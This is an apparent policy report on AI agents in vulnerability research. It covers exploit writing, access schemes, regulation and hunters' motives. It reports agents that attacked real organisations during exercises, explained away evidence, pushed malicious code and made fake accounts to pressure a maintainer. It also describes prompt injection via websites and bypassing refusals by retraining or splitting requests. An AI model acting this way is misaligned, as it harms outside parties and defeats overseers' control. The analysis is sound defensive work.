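So far, attackers haven't had equally good tools at the same time as defenders, although the claim that they will have these tools anyway often implies that they will. Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved four. Barry puts the best open-weight models about six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, and in March Ptacek expected them to take nine months to catch up. During that time, selected defenders can look for flaws that most attackers can't yet find. The delay protects users only if fixes reach them before it ends, and a company's updates can take just as long.

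The delay matters less for attacks like JadePuffer's, because an agent that tries old flaws on neglected servers doesn't need the best model available. Breaking through a browser's layered defences is much harder, so a lead of several months can make a real difference there.

Attackers also go to some trouble to get better models. Google's analysts describe services that sell anonymous access to premium accounts, and automated systems that repeatedly register accounts to exploit free trials. Attackers do this partly to save money, but those satisfied with an open-weight model could just download one. Account controls don't stop every attacker, but getting around them takes time and effort.

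Some of the attackers' tools also came from people who build or study defences. ARTEX and one of the programs used against the Japanese firm are penetration-testing tools. Attackers have experimented with a public add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 flaws collected by a Chinese bug bounty platform. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Villager, a testing tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses DeepSeek to automate whole attacks. Someone who publishes such a tool can't assume that attackers would have had it anyway, because they may get it from that publication. But withholding a harness as simple as Carlini's scripts would gain very little.

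The argument is therefore strongest for a software maker deciding whether to run agents on its own code. If the author of Smallpix refuses to run them, attackers still have the same tools and the length check is still missing. The argument is much weaker for someone deciding whether to release a more capable model or a better attack tool, since that decision can change what attackers have and when they get it.

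## Should agents write working exploits, or only find and repair flaws?

An agent testing Smallpix for its author can stop once it has a photograph that crashes the program, or continue until it has one that takes over the web server. Both photographs rely on the same missing length check, and the fix is the same. Continuing takes more work and produces an exploit that a thief could use, so the author needs a good reason to want one.

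### What an exploit adds to a crash

An exploit proves that a reported flaw is real. This matters to maintainers like curl's, who lost a lot of time in 2025 to reports of flaws that didn't exist. JKU calls for agents to supply demonstrations for this reason, and adds that defenders are no worse off than before when an agent misses a real flaw. This slightly understates the risk, because an owner who trusts a clean result may stop looking for flaws.

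For most memory errors, though, a crash is enough to prove the flaw. Mozilla's engineers fix Firefox from tests that trigger the error, without waiting for an exploit. Anthropic (2026) counts crashes and even untested hypotheses as candidates on its dashboard of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. Outside security firms help check these candidates before maintainers hear about them.

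Demonstrating some flaws requires carrying out the attack. For the private-albums flaw in Smallpix, the only convincing proof is to open another user's album. The hunter can do this harmlessly with two accounts on her own copy, but a strict ban on exploits would stop an agent from doing even that.

Exploits also help people rank flaws by danger, because a crash is a poor guide to that danger. Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, list such ranking among the main defensive uses of exploit writing. In their tests on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, agents did better with flaws that people had reported than with crashes from a fuzzer, which are often shallow.

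But one of those fuzzer crashes was dangerous. It came from a five-line program that crashed only a debugging version of V8. The ordinary version showed a harmless error message, so a maintainer might reasonably have given the flaw a low priority. GPT-5.4 found the underlying cause of the error, changed the program so that the ordinary version read memory it shouldn't, and eventually ran commands on the machine. The exploit failed once Wang and colleagues turned the usual defences back on, and knowing that would also help a maintainer decide how urgent the fix was.

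A maintainer learns much less from an agent's failure to write an exploit. Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 such flaws. When Wang and colleagues combined every model's results and added some longer runs, they counted 239 exploited flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview in its standard two hours per flaw. A maintainer who treated every flaw Mythos Preview failed to exploit as harmless would have been wrong about at least 82 of them on machines without the usual defences.

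An attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average. Most attempts failed, so each successful exploit cost about $260, which is cheap compared with an expert's time. Using exploits to rank flaws is worth the money when a project has more flaws than it can repair, but a maintainer who plans to fix every flaw promptly doesn't need a ranking.

Exploits are hardest to replace when the goal is to test a defence. A list of crashes could not have shown how many of Mythos Preview's exploits the usual defences stop. Mozilla got similar evidence about another defence, its frozen prototypes, from agents' failed attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox.

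### The case for training agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and train agents to attack. Tools that detect flaws can identify what is wrong with the code, but they are poor at predicting how attackers would exploit it. An agent that attacks a copy of the system can show which flaws attackers would choose and how they would combine them. Penetration testers already do this, but there are too few of them to match attackers who use agents on thousands of targets.

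Zhuo and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can keep the skill away from attackers. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't help much, because a model that understands code can work out an attack it has never read about. Anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Filters that check one request at a time may miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

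They make three proposals:

- **Better tests.** Researchers should measure every stage of an attack and of the defence against it. Existing tests left out important stages, such as combining several exploits or controlling a machine after breaking in.
- **Agents that learn to attack.** Most attack agents followed a procedure that an expert had written, and didn't improve with experience. Developers should train them on practice networks, where a model can earn a reward each time an exploit works and may discover methods that nobody has written down.
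- **Strict containment.** Developers should grade each version of an agent by its attacking ability and let the grade determine where it may run. The strongest should stay inside isolated copies of real systems that log everything they do. Developers would use those logs to produce fixes and tests, and to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They could then release the defensive agents to everyone.

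Zhuo and colleagues say that teaching agents to hack is defensible only if the skill serves defence, so the argument depends on containing that skill. It also assumes that developers can make an agent that is good at defence but bad at attacking. Claude Opus 4.6 offers some support for this, because it was good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. However, Mythos Preview was much better at exploitation, and diagnosing a memory error takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. As models improve, developers may find it harder to separate the two skills.

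Training agents specifically to attack also looks less necessary than it did when Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026. Mythos Preview, which appeared two months later, had no specific training for cybersecurity, according to Happe and colleagues. Its skill at attacking apparently came from its general skill at programming and long tasks. If so, defenders can get strong attack agents without special training, but a company also can't keep the skill out of its models just by not teaching it.

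Zhuo and colleagues considered the objection that criminals might find agents too unreliable to use. They answered that criminals adopt imperfect tools once the tools are cheap enough. The attacks later that year support this answer. They found it harder to say how to ensure that only defenders use the skill. They suggested strict controls on access but called the problem a significant challenge.

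### What a finished exploit puts at risk

Someone who steals a finished exploit can use it straight away, without having to write one from a flaw report. Even after the software's maker releases a fix, the exploit still works against anyone who hasn't installed it. An agent that writes exploits for hundreds of flaws therefore leaves its owner with a collection to guard. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could also complete an agent's unfinished exploit, so the owner has to guard the failed attempts too.

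Publishing an exploit raises e, the chance in the earlier calculation that attackers will use the flaw against people who haven't updated. How much it helps an attacker depends on his tools. An attacker with one of the best models might save a couple of hours, while one with a weaker model, such as GLM-5.1, might never have produced a working exploit without the published one.

Withholding the exploit doesn't remove this risk, because attackers can start from a crash and write their own. The fuzzer's original crashing inputs for V8 were private, so Wang and colleagues recovered inputs from the tests that V8's developers had published with their fixes. Attackers could do the same, so a project can reduce the risk by publishing such tests only after most users have updated.

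An exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix, but a model that can write exploits can write another for the next flaw. AI companies can block some exploit writing on their own services. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's standard filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model took its first action. However, Wang and colleagues didn't disguise the purpose of their requests, and they didn't measure how much legitimate flaw hunting the filters would also block.

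### Why agents differ from older attack tools

Security researchers have long published attack tools, but Happe and colleagues argue that agents raise a new problem because their actions, effects and users are all unpredictable. Each older tool the paper discusses was unpredictable or open-ended in one of these respects but limited in the others.

| Tool | What it does | Effects | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
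| Fuzzer | Hard to predict | Limited to a list of crashes | Mostly defenders with the right equipment |
| Network scanner in a power plant | Follows fixed rules | Could disrupt fragile equipment | The few people with access |
| Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits | Runs a fixed set of attacks | Limited to targets the user picks | Many people |
| AI agent | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Many people |

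An agent can act differently each time it runs, and the reason it gives afterwards may not be the real one. Its abilities can also change after release. Suppose someone publishes an attack agent with effective safeguards, and a user later connects it to a better model that gets around them. The agent's author could not reasonably have foreseen this and cannot prevent it.

An agent's effects are hard to predict because it pursues its goal with whatever it finds. A website could even contain hidden instructions that make the agent attack somebody else. A researcher with an exploit for Smallpix can wait until the program's author has fixed the flaw. But coordinated disclosure is almost useless for the agent itself, because it might attack any program and there is no particular maker to warn.

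People used to spend years learning to attack systems, and they learned the profession's ethics along the way. With an agent, users can attack systems without learning either the skills or the ethics.

Happe and colleagues think the combination of unpredictable behavior, effects and users matters most. If only a tool's behavior is unpredictable, its developer can compensate by limiting the damage it can do or the number of people who have it, but this isn't possible when all three are unpredictable. This is a strong objection to releasing a capable attack agent to everyone, but a much weaker one to a software maker running an agent on an isolated copy of its own program, because the isolation limits the effects and the maker chooses the users.

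Two of these researchers, Happe and Cito, had earlier leaned towards publishing prototype attack agents, with people approving dangerous steps. Their 2025 paper, *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 such agents and found that the publications on 13 of them discussed ethics. The most common justification was that defenders needed to prepare. A fifth of the papers said the prototype was too limited for real use. One made a similar argument about its small set of exploits, though its system had fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks. By 2026, Happe, Cito and Wachter thought that better models had weakened the claim that prototypes were harmless, and they advised developers not to release the weights of models with offensive abilities.

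### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI agents attacked real organisations during security exercises. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise.

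By September Anthropic thought this had been too charitable. It concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they were doing.

The models differed in how readily they stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of its incident, it took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

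In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in October that nobody was harmed, but that alignment failures had contributed to the incident, meaning that the model had not reliably acted as intended or kept within its limits.

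Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI had also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

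Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is a reason for agents to stop at a crash when a crash is enough. An agent told to break in and retrieve a secret may find that the easiest route goes through somebody else's system, while an agent looking for a photograph that crashes its own copy of Smallpix has little reason to touch anyone else's computer.

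Safeguards help less with exploit writing than with other work. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But people who legitimately write exploits often need a model without those filters, as Wang and colleagues did for ExploitGym. Isolation is therefore more important, because exploit writing needs safeguards most and is often done without them.

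### Fixes and proofs

An agent can also go straight from a crash to a repair, writing a patch and a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The project can run the test on later versions in case the flaw comes back. A tested fix protects users more directly than an exploit does, though somebody still has to check that the fix removes the cause of the flaw and not just the one crash.

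A more ambitious alternative is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can never do certain things. A computer checks every step. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software.

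The proofs started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the library. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however long it runs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure, and Claude then had to prove that statement.

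The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A program checks them, so nobody has to read them. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads a common file format. Claude prepared fixes. The project therefore found and repaired flaws without needing an exploit for each one.

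A proof like this for Smallpix could show that no photograph under 64 MB can crash the code that reads captions. That would be far more reassuring than an agent's failure to find a flaw there, but it has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of the program that the test reaches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the project's total at 239 such starting points across the 123 libraries.
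- It applies to a version of the program for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, which run different machine code.
- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's own internal checks. It wouldn't reveal the private-albums flaw, which causes none of these.

To prove that the albums are private, somebody would first have to state exactly who may see what. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that no proof can guarantee that such a statement matches what people meant. A person has to check, which can mean reading a thousand lines for a complete cryptographic system. Even careful projects miss things. Gunton reports that people later discovered gaps in the formal verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, Succinct's system for proving that a program ran correctly.

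Cheaper proofs also won't get every program verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL may lack the precise definitions and tools that proofs need, and that people may not adopt verified software even when it exists. Anthropic's approach may avoid part of the language problem because it works on a program's machine instructions rather than its source code.

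### What is enough for each task?

| Task | What is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Convince a maintainer that a memory error is real | A crash on the finder's own copy |
| Show that users can see each other's private data | A demonstration with test accounts |
| Protect users from a known flaw | A tested fix, once they install it |
| Rule out crashes in one well-defined component | A machine-checked proof |
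| Choose which of many flaws to fix first | Crashes and expert judgement, with exploit attempts for doubtful cases |
| Find out whether a sandbox or other defence works | A working exploit, on an isolated copy |

Smallpix's author rarely needs more than the first three rows. An agent that produces a crash but no exploit, then helps with the fix, can do nearly all of that work. Working exploits are most useful to the makers of browsers, operating systems and other software with layered defences, and to projects with more flaws than they can repair. Far fewer people therefore need an agent that writes exploits than one that finds and fixes flaws.

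## Who should have access to these agents, and under what rules?

Smallpix's developer can find and fix most flaws with a model that anyone can buy. Testing a browser's sandbox or breaking into a client's network takes an agent that will write exploits. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reserving their strongest exploit-writing agents for customers they had vetted, but anyone can download an open-weight model without being vetted.

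### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the first partners to receive it, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credits. Anthropic's reason for restricting access was that the software industry needed time to prepare, which Willison (2026) accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

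In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The project had about 200 members at the time, at most about one for every thousand in that estimate.

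A company can't choose that many partners by hand. OpenAI was already letting people apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in mid-April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber and began to focus less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them. It launched its Daybreak programme in May and added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Google opened its Fairwind Program in September. In October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three.

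### What the companies require

| Scheme | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised break-ins |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
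| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking reported flaws, reviewing code, testing fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Writing exploits, authorised break-ins |
| Google, Fairwind Program | Organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, authorised simulated attacks |

People outside these schemes can still use the public models to review their own code and fix known flaws. Public models often differ from the restricted ones in their filters. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable declines risky security requests or passes them to another model.

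Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to have a paid plan and show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must offer evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

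OpenAI also requires individuals to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. Existing members had until October 1 to get one. A stolen password alone is then not enough to take over a verified account, which matters because criminals already buy access to other people's AI accounts. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, and that only internal security teams may use its models.

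Checking someone's identity doesn't reveal what they will do next, so the companies also monitor use. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Its staff review requests that automatic filters flag. Google makes its partners track their own employees' use. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says programs can normally reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. None of the three lets a member pass its access on to customers without separate permission.

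The companies have given their most trusted customers more freedom as the models have improved. When Google launched Fairwind, its main offering was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model that worked with the CodeMender repair agent. By November, Google was offering vetted defenders its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon with no cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few Red customers and planned to offer it to the rest within weeks.

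### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the exploit-writing tier at Anthropic or OpenAI. One who wants to win Apple's reward for a remote attack on a phone has to write the exploit without Anthropic's or OpenAI's least restricted models, which are available to firms with the required documentation.

OpenAI also relaxes its filters for her only on weaker models. Daybreak Blue covers models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never got into the Zero Energy test network, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard filters unless the customer has Red access. OpenAI's earlier rules gave verified defenders relaxed filters on GPT-5.5, its main model at the time, so they have fallen further behind the customers with the best access. OpenAI says it is working on relaxed filters for Astra in the Blue tier. Anthropic treats individuals better in this respect, because Defense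 Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, although not for developing exploits.

Small companies can qualify for Red Team Access, but a testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential needs at least two certified testers, recent evidence of client work and a business registration at least a year old. The last condition excludes new firms, however skilled their founders are. Anthropic aims to answer these applications in two weeks but says high demand is slowing its responses.

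O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they rely on can't. Independent maintainers then receive reports of the flaws that other people's agents find. This fairly describes curl's year, but the companies have started to address the problem. Maintainers can apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI as individuals. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, non-profits and critical infrastructure organisations to request them. Credits help a maintainer check reports, but they help much less with reviewing fixes and preparing releases, the work that curl's small team ran out of time to do.

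The effect on poorer countries is harder to measure. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so there are probably fewer defenders there with experience of these tools. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or force the applicant to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but they can count against an honest hospital because of its country's government.

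People in these countries benefit when a company elsewhere repairs a browser or an encryption library they use. But nobody in California is likely to examine the payment system of a regional bank in Malawi, or a health ministry's appointment website. Software written for one country needs defenders who know it exists and have permission to test it.

Filters can also block defenders during an attack, when they need to analyse the intruder's code quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used one to respond to a security incident after a commercial model refused to help. Verified access would solve this for organisations that applied beforehand, but even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a company that applies only after discovering an intruder.

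### The cost of open release

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A hospital can use one to examine stolen patient records without sending them to an AI company, and can keep using it if the developer changes its rules. A criminal gets the same advantages. A company that sells access to a model can close his account, read his requests or quickly strengthen its filters, but it can't do any of this once he runs the model on his own computer.

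How much restricting access matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If the lag is six to seven months, as Barry estimates, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview around October or November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. In March, Ptacek forecast that Chinese open-weight models would catch up in nine months, which would be December 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. A lag measured on benchmarks may not hold for real attacks, but all three estimates suggest that restricting a model delays others' access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

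The case for withholding an open-weight model depends on how well it can attack compared with the models already available. If a developer publishes a weaker model, criminals gain little and defenders get another tool that they can run privately. If the new model would be the strongest attacker that anyone can download, publishing it ends the defenders' lead for good, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer could let defenders use such a model for several months before publishing it.

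This works only if other developers also wait. The best open-weight models for cyber tasks are Chinese, so an American or European ban on publishing open-weight models would mainly affect models that attackers don't need. Google has an interest in selling its own models, but its security chief does not propose a ban. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) says that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complicated repairs and leave teams to build their own tools, and promises to work with the developers of open-weight models to balance openness and security.

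### What happened when governments controlled exploits

Governments have tried to restrict attack software before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on intrusion software. They wanted to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments, but the wording also covered technology for developing such software. Researchers could reasonably fear that they would need an export licence to explain an exploit to a colleague abroad, or to the maker of the flawed program.

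Researchers, bug bounty platforms and large software makers objected that the controls would obstruct the international exchange of reports needed for repairs. According to Happe and colleagues, the United States declined to apply the rules as first written, and members later narrowed them to allow harmless security work. The changes members agreed to in 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks.

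The mistake was to define the controlled object by what it could do. A surveillance company's exploit and a researcher's demonstration can contain the same code and differ only in who sends it, who receives it and why. The 2017 exemptions are based on purpose instead. A rule that banned AI agents from writing any exploits would have the same problem, because it would also ban the harmless test that proves Smallpix's albums aren't private.

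Ptacek worries about this kind of law in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. He has no strong view on AI regulation, but he expects politicians to write bad rules for security research after ransomware forces hospitals back to paper charts. His profession has long treated a flaw as a fact about the world that people are better off knowing. He doubts that lawmakers share this view, or that they will see that such rules burden people who obey the law more than attackers. A registered testing company would obey a licensing law and pay for lawyers, while the attacker who stole South Korean bank data had already broken the law and was using a free tool with a Chinese model.

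One of his friends, who works on policy, is more optimistic, citing the failure of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and national policy that recognises the defensive value of such research. Events since March have partly supported that optimism.

### The rules of 2026

In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require developers to get a licence or advance approval.

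The government still gained influence over who gets access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* explains that agencies must design classified tests to decide which models are strong enough at cyber tasks for the framework to cover them. Participating developers may then work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A foreign hospital or an unaffiliated researcher has no obvious way to challenge a choice based on secret tests.

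The US government also has stronger powers than the order suggests. In 2026 it used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's models weren't off the market for long, since Fable 5.1 was on general sale by September 1. But a hospital that had built its defences around the suspended models would have lost access to those models through no fault of its own. Defenders therefore have a practical reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

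The European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems and models that people develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A university can therefore build an attack agent for a study and run it on isolated machines without meeting the Act's requirements. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and neither exemption makes it legal to break into someone else's computer.

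The EU AI Act requires developers that put a very capable general-purpose model on the European market to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities as one such risk. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties. The duties do not determine which researchers or companies should get access.

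### Should some of this work follow the rules of hazardous biology?

Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing two safeguards from biology. Institutions specially review "dual-use research of concern", such as a study that could help doctors but might also help somebody make a weapon, and laboratories handle dangerous organisms at graded levels of containment. For AI, a review board would judge how a new attack model might spread before its developers published it. Researchers could test a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, but only in isolation, and they wouldn't release it.

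The comparison with research on dangerous viruses works best for containment. In 2026 several models broke into real organisations during exercises because their test environments were connected to the internet. If the laboratories had been required to prove beforehand that these environments were isolated, as virus laboratories are, they might have caught the mistake. The requirement would be a small burden compared with the harm an escaped agent could do.

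Review before publication is harder to copy from biology. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits how many people can misuse a published method, whereas running a language model costs very little. A review board could therefore stop a university from publishing an agent, but an anonymous programmer could still write a similar one. The board would also have to consider more than scientific novelty, because a paper with no new ideas may still do harm if it makes a known attack much cheaper.

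Slow review also does more harm in software, because existing flaws keep endangering people while a board deliberates. If every agent that could write an exploit needed approval, maintainers might wait months for a tool that criminals were already using. Developers shouldn't need special review to scan their own photo programs, but it makes more sense for a small class of work, such as training a model to attack power grids or publishing the weights of a model that is better at attacks than any before it.

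### What human approval can prevent

Another common proposal is that an agent should ask a person before it does anything dangerous. Suppose the Smallpix hunter's agent finds a password in the code and is about to try it on a company's server. If it has to ask first, she can see that the server isn't hers and refuse. The same check might have prevented some of the incidents in testing, if the person approving each new target had looked up who owned it.

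Human approval works only if the person giving it understands what she is approving. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took more than 15 hours to break into Zero Energy, and few people would read every command carefully for that long. Happe and colleagues add that handing a task to an interactive tool may set off many hidden steps, so the user approves the goal without seeing how the agent will reach it. They also expect companies to prefer fully autonomous agents and give up this oversight.

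Approval is more useful at a few important points. The owner can decide in advance which machines the agent may touch, and the network can block all others, so that safety doesn't depend on someone watching around the clock. A person can review serious findings and repairs before anyone acts on them. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers similar advice and tells them to name a reviewer before their first task.

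None of this restrains a criminal, who can approve the attack himself. Happe and colleagues therefore call human approval a safety measure, not a security measure. Anthropic's rule for Red Team Access requires permission from someone with authority over the target, but a testing team could lie about having it, and someone running an open-weight model at home isn't subject to the rule.

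## What do practitioners get from the work, and what has automation changed for them?

People hunt for vulnerabilities for several reasons at once, and automation has affected some of these more than others. Total bounty payments on the largest platform rose in 2026, although several well-known programmes cut their rewards or stopped paying. Some practitioners found more serious flaws than ever but enjoyed the work less, while others were glad to hand over the parts that bored them.

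### Why people hunt

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list every benefit of bounty work they could think of. They then asked 159 hunters to rate how important each benefit was to them, and interviewed 24 people about their answers. The table gives the eight benefits rated highest.

| Benefit | Hunters who listed it, of 56 | Relative importance |
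|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 20 | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 |
| Flexible hours and location | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career opportunities | 11 | 0.091 |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Helping others | 5 | 0.062 |

The scores in the last column show how often hunters put one benefit above another, which is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of both scores. Hunters put money above enjoyment about 58% of the time (0.191 ÷ 0.331) and enjoyment above helping others 69% of the time.

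HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, found a similar ranking of motives among its own users. *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) found that 85% hacked to learn, 76% to make money, 65% for fun, 62% to advance their careers and 47% to protect people and businesses. Akgul and colleagues think such reports look like marketing, and nobody has independently checked them. But learning and money were also the top two motives in the university study, with enjoyment third, which makes HackerOne's result more believable.

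A person may want recognition and still care more about other things, so the two surveys can both be right even though they seem to disagree. Akgul and colleagues were surprised to find reputation near the bottom of their ranking. In HackerOne's survey, 57% of the people who reported flaws to disclosure programmes did so partly to build a reputation on the platform.

Community is also hard to measure with a list. Only three of the 56 hunters named it as a benefit, but 22 of the 24 interviewees described hunters sharing information with each other, even though only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Eighteen studied other people's published reports, partly to see how the finder had thought about the problem. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek remembers conferences in the 1990s where people huddled around terminals and taught each other how programs use memory. He found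 it fun partly because so few people knew these things, and he still loves to read how somebody worked out a trick.

Few hunters live on bounties. In the larger survey, 90 of the 115 people who reported their income earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties, and about four in five spent under 20 hours a week hunting. Most were men under 30. Akgul and colleagues began collecting answers in 2019, so their results describe what hunters got from the work years before agents could do it.

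### More serious flaws, less joy

*More Criticals, Less Dopamine* (Dhakal, 2026) describes how agents changed the work of Ananda Dhakal, who had spent years hunting for vulnerabilities and triaging other people's reports. He used to trace suspicious code by hand until he understood whether an attacker could use it, but by August 2026 he hadn't done a deep manual review for months. A model now does much of the analysis and sometimes writes a proof of concept before he has properly opened the relevant files. He then tests the proof of concept and checks that the model hasn't cheated.

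If the Smallpix hunter worked this way, an agent would send her a photograph that crashes the program, and she would confirm that the crash was real. She would no longer be the one who notices that nothing checks the caption's length.

Dhakal started an agent in the background before he began writing the essay, hoping it would find a critical flaw by the time he finished. It reported one partway through, and he confirmed the flaw at the end of the essay.

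He was finding more severe flaws than ever, but he wrote that the "pure dopamine hit of finding a vulnerability is mostly gone". He says that anyone who has done enough triage would rather be a finder, but that finders now do triage too. He still wants to do vulnerability research, but the model does what used to be the most exciting part.

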